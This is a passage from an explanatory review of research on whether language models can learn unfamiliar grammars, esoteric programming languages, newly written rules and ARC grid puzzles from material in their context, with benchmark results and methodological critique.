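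The model received the rules either as a plain list or as a step-by-step analysis that started with single words and combined them into phrases, with blanks where the model had to fill in the meanings. The analysis improved most of the translations. For Chintang, it raised the chrF score by up to 11.9 points. When another language model rated how well the translations conveyed the meaning, the largest gain was 23.4 points out of 100.

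Pei and colleagues say that both versions contained the same linguistic information. Both did contain the same rules, but the analysis also identifies which words each rule applies to and how the words fit together, which is much of what a translator has to work out. When the researchers trained models to write such analyses, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong. The models could use a grammatical rule once someone else had connected it to the sentence, much as GPT-4o could predict Mary's behaviour once it was reminded of what she knew.

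In 2026, examples and dictionaries still improve small models' translation much more than passages of grammar do, although examples made little difference in tests of obscure programming languages. The broader claim that models cannot use grammatical rules is wrong, at least for short sentences and small formal grammars. Nobody seems to have tested a leading reasoning model on the divided Kalamang book, which would show whether such a model can also use explanations written for linguists.

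### Working out the grammar from examples

In linguistics olympiads, contestants have to discover the rules that a grammar book would have explained. They receive some words or sentences in a language they have almost certainly never seen, usually with translations, then translate new material and state the rules. *IOLBENCH* (2025) tested models on past problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad, which may have been in the models' training data. *LingBench++* (2025) argued that such tests often mark only the final answers, so they cannot distinguish a model that applies linguistic principles from one that guesses from patterns.

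Sánchez and colleagues avoided both problems. They used the five individual problems of the 2026 olympiad before they were published, and members of the official jury marked the answers and explanations without knowing which model had written them. The jury used the same marking scheme for the 255 human contestants, who are a demanding baseline because most are secondary school pupils who qualified through national competitions.

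Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 out of 100, well above the 70.0 needed for a gold medal and equivalent to fourth place. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. Other models were far behind. Even when the researchers combined the answers of four medium-sized open models, using the solutions to pick the best answer for each task, the result scored only 20.3, below at least half of the contestants. Prior knowledge of the languages did not explain the leading models' success. When the researchers removed each language's name and background from the problems, Claude's automatic score fell by only 3 points, well within the margin of error.

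These results show that a leading model can find and state grammatical rules, although the total combines the marks for explanations and translations. The jury noticed that contestants tended to build one compact analysis that covered all the data, while models more often reasoned from one task to the next. In a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini first gave the explanation that object names were formed by doubling colour names. In a later task about how the colour words were formed, it switched to the correct account, in which some colour words come from doubling and others from comparison. The procedure may have caused part of this inconsistency, since the researchers asked for a separate explanation with each task.

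The leading models also tended to miss broad patterns that contestants sometimes found. In the problem on Komnzo, another language of New Guinea, none of the models identified the morpheme *-a-*, which appears in sentences about the more distant past. But models and people mostly found the same things hard. The items in the marking schemes that few contestants got right were usually ones that few models got right, with a rank correlation of 0.57.

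## Programming in unfamiliar languages from their documentation

Programming languages avoid two of the problems with the Kalamang test, because their documentation can state every rule exactly and an examiner can mark an answer by running it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or challenges rather than for practical work. Models had to solve 80 problems in each of five languages. The problems were divided into four tiers of 20, ranging from printing a line of text to classical algorithms. For each language, the table shows how many GitHub projects carry its tag (Python's tag has 684,596) and the most problems that any model solved.

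| Language | What a program looks like | GitHub projects | Best result out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | A grid of characters that the computer reads in any of four directions | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1 |
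| Shakespeare | A play, in which "a big big cat" means 4 | 11 | 2 |

The prompt included the language's full documentation, with its commands, rules and some examples. A solution counted only if it gave the right output in all six test cases.

### One problem in two languages

One of the easy problems is to read a line of text and print it. In Python, the solution is `print(input())`. In Brainfuck, it can be `,[.,]`.

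Each memory cell in Brainfuck holds a number from 0 to 255. The comma reads one character and stores its code number in the current cell, and the full stop prints the character with that number. The brackets mark a loop that repeats until the current cell contains 0, which is also what the comma stores when there is nothing left to read. If the input is "Hi", the program runs like this:

| Command | What happens | Number in the cell |
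|---|---|---|
| `,` | Reads H | 72 |
| `[` | The cell is not 0, so the loop starts | 72 |
| `.` | Prints H | 72 |
| `,` | Reads i | 105 |
| `]` | The cell is not 0, so the loop repeats | 105 |
| `.` | Prints i | 105 |
| `,` | Finds no more input | 0 |
| `]` | The cell is 0, so the loop ends | 0 |

Adding two numbers is much harder. The paper shows one model's first attempt, `,>,[<+>-]<.`, in which `>` and `<` move to the next or previous cell, and `+` and `-` change a cell by one. The program reads two characters into neighbouring cells and adds the second to the first, one unit at a time. But if the input is "5 7", the second character is the space. The codes for 5 and a space are 53 and 32, which add up to 85, the code for U, so the program prints U instead of 12. A correct program must skip the space, handle minus signs and numbers of any length, and turn the total back into digits, which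 someone could get wrong even if they knew all eight commands.

### What the models scored

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript, so the problems were not too hard. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2%, or nine of the 80, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98. It could revise each program up to five times, seeing the test inputs, the expected outputs and what its program had produced. No model solved any problem above the easy tier in any of the five esoteric languages.

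Putting three solved examples in the prompt made little difference. The largest improvement was GPT-5.4's in Befunge-98, from two problems (2.5%) to seven (8.8%), all from the 20 easy ones. Sharma and Chopra give the average gain as 0.8 percentage points, which is about the average rise in the best score for each language. Across all five models and languages, solutions rose from 26 to 31 in 2,000 attempts, a gain of 0.25 points. An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that examples in the context mainly activate what a model learned in training and do not enable "genuine learning".

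Faults in the materials make that conclusion doubtful. The paper prints the Brainfuck documentation in full, including an example program for adding two digits. That program never finishes, because its first loop moves one cell to the right on every pass and never reaches a cell that contains 0. A sample Shakespeare program in the paper sets a value with the line "You are 72", which the same group's later documentation lists as invalid.

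The solved examples were also among the 80 problems. The Whitespace prompt included a program that prints "Hello World", and printing "Hello World" was one of the problems. If the researchers scored that problem, as the totals out of 80 imply, a model could have solved it by copying the program, but none did. Copying doesn't require understanding the language, so the zero for Whitespace may be due more to the difficulty of writing invisible characters than to a failure to learn from the documentation.

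### Two kinds of failure

Sharma and Chopra sorted GPT-5.4's failures by when they occurred. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of the failures were programs that broke the language's rules. Another 35–60% ran to the end but gave the wrong output. The model usually chose a suitable algorithm but made mistakes translating it into the language's operations, such as moving one cell too far.

In the other three languages, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program could start. GPT-5.4 wrote lines for Shakespeare characters without first introducing them, and put visible text into Whitespace programs even when instructed not to. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the models had not learned the syntax of these rarer languages, whereas in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 they knew the syntax but could not express the algorithm.

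The division is less clear for Shakespeare. According to the EsoLang-Bench project page, which describes the first version of the benchmark, 59.2% of the errors in that language occurred while the program was running. Those programs had the form of a play, but the dialogue gave the wrong instructions.

### Scarce data or hard languages

The main objection to the benchmark is that these languages are hard for anyone, and Sharma and Chopra report no human baseline. One of them wrote solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation, but could also run each program to check it. They say this shows the tasks are possible, but make no claim about how a typical programmer would do.

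Sharma and Chopra reply in an appendix that difficulty alone does not explain leading models' low scores. AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made new mathematical discoveries, and models write good code in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. In a test of mathematical functions built up in layers, scores fell gradually as layers were added, with no sudden drop to zero. Sharma and Chopra infer that the shortage of training data is the main cause, but acknowledge that they have not proved it. They say that proof would require building a small artificial language and varying how much of it a model saw in training.

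The reply shows that models can solve hard problems, as the Python results already had, but it doesn't address how hard it is to write a long Brainfuck program without a mistake. The paper itself names the languages' deliberately exotic design as a more important cause of difficulty than the lack of data. The scores also don't rise with the amount of data. Models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many tagged projects. Brainfuck may not even be unfamiliar. A Brown University course that asks students to use AI with esoteric languages tells them to choose something more obscure, because there is "a fair bit of code" in it.

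Models can learn more from examples when a language is closer to one they know. Sharma and Chopra contrast their results with those of Michael Wang and colleagues (2025), who tested models on four rare languages. Examples raised the score in one of them, Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to Pyth's similarity to Python, which lets a model reuse its knowledge of Python. Pyth's commands resemble Python's more in what they do than in how they look, since Pyth shortens many Python operations to single characters. If this explanation is right, learning Pyth is near transfer, while learning Brainfuck is far transfer.

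Scarce training data can be a serious obstacle even when a language has an ordinary design. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested six models on Gleam and MoonBit, two general-purpose languages with almost no training data. Further training on the little code available helped most, but the best scores on a set of hard problems were still 12% in Gleam and 26% in MoonBit.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, came closer to separating unfamiliarity from difficulty. They gave 11 models the formal rules of a small language and asked what its programs would do. In one version, familiar symbols exchanged meanings, so that + meant subtract and − meant add. In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the symbols. Neither version made the rules more complicated. Accuracy reached 90% with the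 usual meanings, but dropped by as much as 40 to 60 points when the meanings changed and the programs became more complex. Some of that drop comes from the added complexity, so it overstates the effect of unfamiliarity alone. The exchanged symbols also require a model to override a habit, as the scrambled alphabets did.

### A rare language with a practical use

Form is a language that particle physicists use to process very long formulas. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, September 2026) tested several large open models on it. Without documentation, none of the programs they wrote for 100 tasks ran. With a short guide in the context, up to 65% ran, but no model got the expected result in more than 5.6% of the tasks that could be checked. This figure is probably too low, because many of the task instructions left out details that affected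 the answer. On 664 fully specified calculations, the best of these models, GLM-5.2, got 75.5% right with the guide.

The guide therefore helped the models a great deal. They may have known some Form already, though, since the larger ones solved a fair number of self-contained tasks without the guide.

Chargeishvili also fine-tuned a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 4,633 checked examples. Without the guide, it got 97.7% of the 664 calculations right but solved only 6 of 41 tasks from an independent tutorial. GLM-5.2 solved 9 of them with the guide, but the difference is too small to show which model was better. Fine-tuning made the small model very good at tasks similar to its training examples, though it did no better than the large models at less familiar ones.

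### Coding agents with an interpreter

The results in the esoteric languages changed greatly when models could edit files, run programs and try again, as programmers do. A model in a harness that allows this is called a coding agent. The first version of EsoLang-Bench included a small trial of coding agents, and the best one solved 11 of the 80 problems in Brainfuck (13.8%).

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) repeated the test in June 2026 with a fuller setup. The agents could run their programs any number of times and had three attempts at each problem. They worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse their earlier code. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the software that runs the programs, was too slow.

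| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

GPT-5.4 now solved 79 Brainfuck problems, up from at most 5 in the original study, and averaged 99.7% across the four languages. The documentation had changed along with the interpreter, and now included short, correct pieces of code for common jobs such as copying a cell.

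The two strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves, a technique called metaprogramming. Nobody had told them to do this. To add two numbers, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, but the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. In Python, the agent could name each memory cell and let the computer keep track of which cell it was on.

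When the researchers made the agents write Brainfuck directly, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems and Opus 27. Both solved far fewer than with Python, but GPT-5.4's total was still almost six times its best result in the original study. Much of the original failure was therefore a failure of performance. To write a program that generates correct Brainfuck, an agent has to know what the commands do and how to combine them. It leaves the bookkeeping to the computer, as GPT-4 did when it used code to count letters in a scrambled alphabet. People need help with the bookkeeping too. In a short Brainfuck program that multiplies two numbers, the programmer Hillel Wayne adds notes on what each cell contains.

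As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published results for newer models on these languages, or for any of these agents on Unlambda. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems in November 2026, which would also guard against models having trained on the public ones.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether weaker agents could learn the successful strategy from an explanation. They added written advice to the prompt, telling the agents to generate the code with another program, build reusable parts and test them. In a second condition, the agents got the same advice and a small library of working Python code that contained no solutions to the problems.

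| Agent | Brainfuck problems solved without help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The advice alone barely helped, much as grammatical explanations had added little to examples in translation. The researchers think Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could follow the idea but could not build the code it required. Their higher scores with the library show that material in the context can help a model with an unfamiliar language far more than the three examples in the original study did. Because the library supplied much of the code, the scores do not show that the two models could have built it themselves after seeing how it was done. Haiku had the same library and still could not combine its parts into working programs.

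## Solving tasks from newly written rules and documents

Few of the documents people give language models are grammars or programming manuals. A clerk might give a model a new regulation, or a technician might give it the manual for a newly released machine, and expect it to work from that text. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, call this ability context learning, which they define as acquiring new knowledge from the context and applying it to a problem. They distinguish it from learning from a few worked examples, which mostly show a model what kind of answer to give.

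The CL-bench test appeared in February 2026. Specialists in various fields wrote 500 contexts with 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. The average task comes with 10,400 tokens of text, or roughly 8,000 words, and the longest with 65,000 tokens. To stop models from relying on memory, the specialists invented the material, altered something real, or chose subjects that were obscure or very new. One context is the criminal code of an invented space treaty, the Sol Accord, which makes licensed artificial intelligences liable for crimes. The model must decide whether a docking AI is guilty, of which offence, and who may prosecute it.

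The specialists also wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements for each task, with 31,607 requirements in all and an average of 16.6 per task. CL-bench counts a task as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on its list.

### Planning a semester

One context is a law school's course book and exam timetable. A second-year student wants two schedules for the coming semester, one with the fewest credits allowed and one with the most. The student has already taken 15 credits this year and explains that they must take at least 14 more, because everyone must take at least 29 a year.

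The course book limits students to between 13 and 18 credits a semester and between 29 and 32 a year. The student calculated the minimum as 29 − 15 = 14. The same calculation with the upper yearly limit gives a maximum of 32 − 15 = 17. The semester limit of 18 is higher, so it doesn't change the maximum.

GPT-5.2 got the smaller schedule right, with two four-credit courses and two three-credit courses. It proposed 18 credits for the larger one, citing the semester limit. It had the yearly limit in its context and an example of the calculation in the question, but did not combine them. Dou and colleagues described no other error, but this one was enough to fail the task.

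### What the models scored

Dou and colleagues tested ten leading models of the time, all with reasoning switched on. On average, they solved 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5.1, solved only 18.1%.

| Category | What the context contains | Tasks | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialist knowledge, such as the Sol Accord | 663 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
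| Rule system application | Games, mathematical systems, programming languages, regulations | 566 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows, such as the course book | 471 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Data, or a simulated environment | 199 | 11.8% | 18.1% |

Dou and colleagues conclude from the last row that models find it harder to discover laws in data than to apply rules they have been given. The detailed scores do not support this well. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, above its overall score. The category's average is low because of observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and simulated environments, where most models solved less than 11%. Some of those tasks require no discovery, such as one in which the model has to identify the corporation mentioned repeatedly in an Ontario regulation on lifts.

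The clearest contrast is between legal tasks about regulations and those about legal advice. Every model solved more than 29% of the regulation tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In Dou and colleagues' example of a regulation task, the model has to quote the sentences in a court's opinion that establish certain rules. The legal advice tasks, such as the one about the docking AI, require the model to apply the law to a set of facts. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on these than on the regulation tasks. This drop reflects the difference between restating an explanation and using it, though the two sets of tasks also differ in their texts and requirements.

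Most models also did worse with longer contexts, solving between 25% and 35% of tasks with contexts of under 4,000 tokens but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. Extra reasoning helped a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at its lowest reasoning setting to 23.7% at its highest.

Dou and colleagues removed the context from 1,000 tasks to check that the tasks depended on it, and GPT-5.1 then solved 0.9% of them. This shows that models need the documents, but not that everything in the documents was new to them. A model that already knows the physics still can't calculate a particle's path without the measurements. Some of the material was familiar. Kimi K2, for example, correctly explained who had forged *Vortigern and Rowena*, a fake Shakespeare play from the 1790s whose first act is one of the contexts.

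### How the answers failed

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, allowing more than one per answer. Depending on the model, it ignored something in the context in 55% to 66% of failed answers, misused something in it in 60% to 66%, and broke a formatting rule in 33% to 46%. Refusals were rare. The stronger models ignored the context less often than the others but misused it about as often. Dou and colleagues infer that stronger models pay more attention to the context but still have trouble interpreting and applying it.

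These labels do not show how serious an error was. In one task, the model is given the positions of an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and must find the angle at which it entered. GPT-5.2 calculated the electron's speed as 8.91 million metres per second along the field and 4.54 million across it, which gives the correct angle of 27.0° (the arctangent of 4.54 / 8.91). The answer failed because GPT-5.2 did not justify its assumption about the field's direction or state the units of the data columns, although it used the right units throughout. This failure does not show whether GPT-5.2 understands how electrons move in a magnetic field.

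In another case, Gemini 3 Pro had to write a program in EZLang, a language invented for beginners, that would check and print the time every 30 minutes and stop at 5:30 pm. Gemini wrote valid EZLang, but its program checked the time only five times, one second apart. Gemini wrote that 30 minutes is 1,800 seconds, that the user could change the numbers later, and that reading the time from text is "tricky". It had learned the language's syntax from the documentation but avoided the hardest part of the task.

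The marking is sometimes at fault. For the Ontario regulation, one requirement is to give the corporation's exact name, but others penalise naming it without support from the excerpt, which does not identify it. GPT-5.1 gave the right name, with a note that it came from memory. Its instructions allowed this, but Dou and colleagues treat the use of outside knowledge as the main failure. A model could hardly meet all the requirements except by luck, though this answer would have failed anyway because it lacked a required quotation.

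GPT-5.1 graded the answers, including its own. It agreed with two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its verdicts found over 90% of them accurate. That is good agreement, but models solve only about a fifth of the tasks, so a few wrong verdicts in every hundred can noticeably change a score.

### The arithmetic of a strict pass

In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in July with GPT-5.1 at medium effort and also counted how many individual requirements it met. The model met 76.01% of the requirements but passed only 22.55% of the tasks.

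The difference looks large, but it could easily have been larger. If a model has the same chance *p* of meeting each of *n* requirements, and meeting one has no effect on the others, then

chance of a strict pass = *p*^*n* = 0.76^16.6 ≈ 0.01

On these assumptions, GPT-5.1 would have passed about 20 of the 1,899 tasks, but it passed about 428. So the failures must cluster, with many in some tasks and none in others.

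Part of the discrepancy arises because the number of requirements per task varies, from a handful to 114. Tasks with few requirements are much easier to pass, and tasks with many don't cancel this out, because their chance of a pass can't fall below zero. If half the tasks had 5 requirements and half had 28, the same calculation would give a pass rate of 13% instead of 1%. But this variation is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy. To get 22.55% without any clustering, about two-thirds of the tasks would need as few as four requirements each, and the rest more than 40.

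One cause of clustering is that a single mistake can break several requirements. In a task about a rowing crew, the context defines a synchronisation score:

score = 100 − 0.5 × average timing error − 0.3 × spread of the errors − 5 × number of badly timed seats

Under the rules in the context, a crew loses efficiency only if its score is below 90. With an average error of 15.9 milliseconds, a spread of 1.3 milliseconds and no badly timed seats, the score is 91.7, so there is no loss. GPT-5.1 reported a score of 87 without showing its working. It then calculated a 0.9% loss of efficiency, 3.2 seconds lost over a race and 15 watts of wasted power. Each of these four results had its own requirement, and GPT-5.1 failed all four.

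GPT-5.1 broke more than one requirement in four out of five of its failed answers, so Zhong and colleagues are too generous when they describe most of the failures as near misses. It failed some 1,470 tasks and missed an average of about five requirements in each, though some of these misses will be knock-on errors, as in the rowing task. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement. Had it met those as well, its score would have risen to about 37%.

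### Listing the rules before answering

Zhong and colleagues think models fail because they overlook local rules about what a valid answer must do. In their example, a model has to find anomalies in a stream of numbered events. The context says that when a number is missing, the log must show the exact flag `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that detects the gap but labels it "missing_id" fails, because it gets the content right but breaks a local rule. The researchers call finding such rules in the context and following them specification acquisition.

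They classified 55.4% of the requirements as local rules and 22.6% as content, and left the rest unclassified. Only 23.3% of the local rules could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the context or the task. GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, which was a local rule in 75.3% of those tasks.

The researchers tried twelve existing methods of retrieving, reorganising or rechecking material, and none scored more than a point higher than giving GPT-5.1 the whole context. They then had GPT-5.1 list the rules that a valid answer must follow, write an answer, check it against the list, and repair it. It did not see the requirements for the task at any stage.

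| Procedure | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 22.55% |
| Answer, check and repair, with no list | 24.32% |
| List the rules, then answer | 26.09% |
| List the rules, answer, check and repair | 28.14% |
| The same, but draft an answer before making the list | 23.67% |
| The same, but with a list made for another task | 22.00% |

The last two rows show that the list had to fit the task and come before the answer. Extra computation does not explain the gain, although the full procedure produced nearly five times as much text as a direct answer. When GPT-5.1 used a similar amount of text to answer several times and take a majority vote, it scored 24.12%. Three people also compared the old and new answers to 100 tasks that had changed from fail to pass. They did not know which answer was which, and they agreed with 92 of the changes.

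Some of the gain may come from information about what examiners look for. The prompt included examples of marking requirements from ten other tasks. Without them, the full procedure scored 26.67%, so about a quarter of the improvement depended on those examples.

The procedure also helped two other models, but all three still failed most of the tasks.

| Model | Requirements met directly | Tasks passed directly | Requirements met with the procedure | Tasks passed with the procedure |
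|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 22.6% | 81.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 16.1% | 76.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.4% | 14.1% | 74.6% | 19.4% |

### Failing to learn the rules or failing to apply them

The original scores suggest that models do not learn an unfamiliar framework from its description, while the reanalysis suggests that they learn most of it but do not apply all of it. Zhong and colleagues favour the second reading because the lists GPT-5.1 wrote covered 94.4% of the local rules it was marked on. If they are right, the failure is one of performance, meaning that the models do not always use what they have learned, as in the theory-of-mind tests where a reminder corrected the errors.

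The 94.4% is the sum of the 62.5% of local rules that the lists covered fully and the 31.9% that they covered partly. Partial coverage means that a list had the main idea but missed an exact wording, a limit or an exception. For example, a list might include logging every gap in the sequence but omit the flag. Under strict scoring, that omission is enough to fail the task.

The same problem affects Zhong and colleagues' claim that GPT-5.1 had listed 83% of the requirements it still failed after using the procedure, but had not carried them out. That 83% combines about 37% that the list covered fully and about 46% that it covered only in part, as calculated from their figures for how often GPT-5.1 met each kind of requirement. The list omitted another 15% and contradicted the other 2%. GPT-5.1 therefore often failed to carry out rules it had listed in full, but more often it had missed some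 or all of the rule.

Local rules do not seem to be a special weakness either. GPT-5.1 met 76.7% of them when answering directly, compared with 73.4% of the content requirements. Local rules account for most of the failures largely because they make up most of the marking. The category is also broader than its name suggests, since only about 14% of the local rules concern layout, exact phrases or tone, while 43% concern checks and special cases. For example, the threshold of 90 in the rowing task is part of how the analysis works, and a model that overlooks it has not fully grasped the system.

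It is also unclear how much a model must learn from the context to meet 76% of the requirements. Any competent answer would meet some of them, such as being polite or leaving peanuts out of a recipe. Neither study reports how many individual requirements a model meets without the context, which would show how many depend on it.

Both readings are therefore partly right about GPT-5.1. It learned enough of most frameworks to give a largely acceptable answer, and it could find many more of the rules when asked to look for them. But it often had only an approximate version of a rule, and it did not reliably combine rules, as the course schedule shows. CL-bench provides little evidence about whether it grasped the principles behind the rules. Most of the published examples require a model to follow a system correctly, and few require it to explain why the system works or to extend it to a case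 the text does not cover.

### People and later models

Dou and colleagues did not test people on CL-bench. They describe context learning as something humans naturally do, but leave a human baseline to later work because suitable participants are hard to find. The specialists who wrote the material know it too well, and other people may lack the background to follow it. Dou and colleagues suggest testing novices who have had a fixed time to study.

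People might also do badly when passing a task means meeting every requirement. Someone with a 95% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would pass only 43% of tasks with 16.6 requirements each. A fair comparison would report the share of requirements that people and models met as well as the share of tasks they passed.

Tencent and Fudan have since released a companion test. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life*, it has 405 tasks and replaces clean professional documents with everyday messages, scattered notes and records of people's activities. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that twelve models solved an average of 14.5% of these tasks, and the best, GPT-5.5, solved 22.2%. Under a less strict standard, which required only part of the list for a pass, every model scored higher but the ranking stayed much the same.

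Another test, *CLBench-V*, adds images and has separate scores for learning new knowledge and applying new information. The best overall score among the six models tested in July 2026 was 0.28 out of 1. InternVL3.5 was the best at learning and Qwen3.5-Plus the best at applying, which is further evidence that being better at one does not always mean being better at the other.

These studies tested models released between 2025 and the first half of 2026, so their scores do not show how well the leading models of December 2026 learn from new documents. Newer results are added to the benchmark's public leaderboard, which is also the source for Epoch AI's *CL-bench*.

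## Finding the intended rule in grid puzzles and games

The tasks in CL-bench come with their rules written out. In grid puzzles, the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples, and in the latest tests the solver gets no examples, just a game to explore. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the tests, defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

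### Solving a puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rules rely on ideas that people grasp without schooling, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

In one of the easier puzzles, every input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row, and every output has three solid rows of colour. Suppose that in the first example the grey cells are on the right in the top row, in the middle of the second row and on the left in the bottom row, and the output rows are green, yellow and red. The colours could depend on the order of the rows or on where the grey cells are. In the second example, all three grey cells are on the right and all three output rows are green, so the colour must depend on where the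 grey cell is, with green for right, yellow for middle and red for left. If the new grid has its grey cells on the left, on the left and in the middle, the output rows should be red, red and yellow.

For years, language models could hardly solve such puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had been trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7% on a separate set, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for those in ARC-AGI-1, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Models still took less time to reach high scores on the newer set. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026.

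### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid does not show which rule a model used to produce it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to state their rule in words as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 test grids that are easier than ARC's and cover 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. The researchers judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted all the examples but missed the concept, or a wrong one that did not fit the examples.

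Models usually receive a grid as digits, one for each colour, which allows shortcuts that a picture does not. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was instead to find the digits that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second, or the only one if there is just one. The invented rows below show how the two rules can give the same answer.

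| Row | Middle digit | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 4 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 6 2 6 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 1 4 | 1 | 4 |

No one could tell from the first three rows alone which rule Claude was using. On the real puzzle, Claude's rule gave the correct grid. But the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so a rule that depends on their numerical value doesn't describe anything in the picture.

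The next table gives results for models that could run code while they worked. The last four columns group the correct grids by the rule that came with them.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
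| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When the puzzles were presented as text, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. For people, the share was 7%, or 9% excluding unclear rules.

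An unintended rule is less likely to work on the next grid, though it is not a mistake in itself. The published percentages imply that o3 got the grid right in 264 of the 275 cases where it stated the intended rule (96%), but in only 76 of the 137 where it stated an unintended one (55%). Some of that difference may arise because harder puzzles lead to more unintended rules.

With images, accuracy understated how well the models grasped the rules, though it overstated this with text. All three models did far worse with images, often because they misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids and got 29.2% right, while Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% right.

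The amount a solver has to write also affects the score. People got 89% of the grids about tidying up a picture right and 61% of those about counting, while o3 with text got 46.7% of the tidying grids and 80.0% of the counting grids right. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a short row of cells, but tidying up a picture means copying most of a grid without a mistake.

The comparison with people is incomplete because they saw only pictures, and nobody has tested whether people given digits would also use numerical shortcuts. The experimenters also kept no rules from people who got the grid wrong. The models' rules varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the grids three times, each model gave the same category of rule all three times in only about 55% of cases. A model's single attempt should be compared with the human figure of 73%, which also describes individual attempts,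 rather than with the 476 of 480 grids for which at least one person gave both the right grid and the intended rule.

In a smaller test, the researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &. GPT-5.2 kept most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1, where its score fell from about 79% to 65%. On ARC-AGI-2, its score fell from about 23% to 15%. The researchers suspect that training on ARC puzzles had made the model rely on the usual digits. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder to process, as Hebrew letters were for GPT-5 in the translation experiment.

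### Using one rule in several ways

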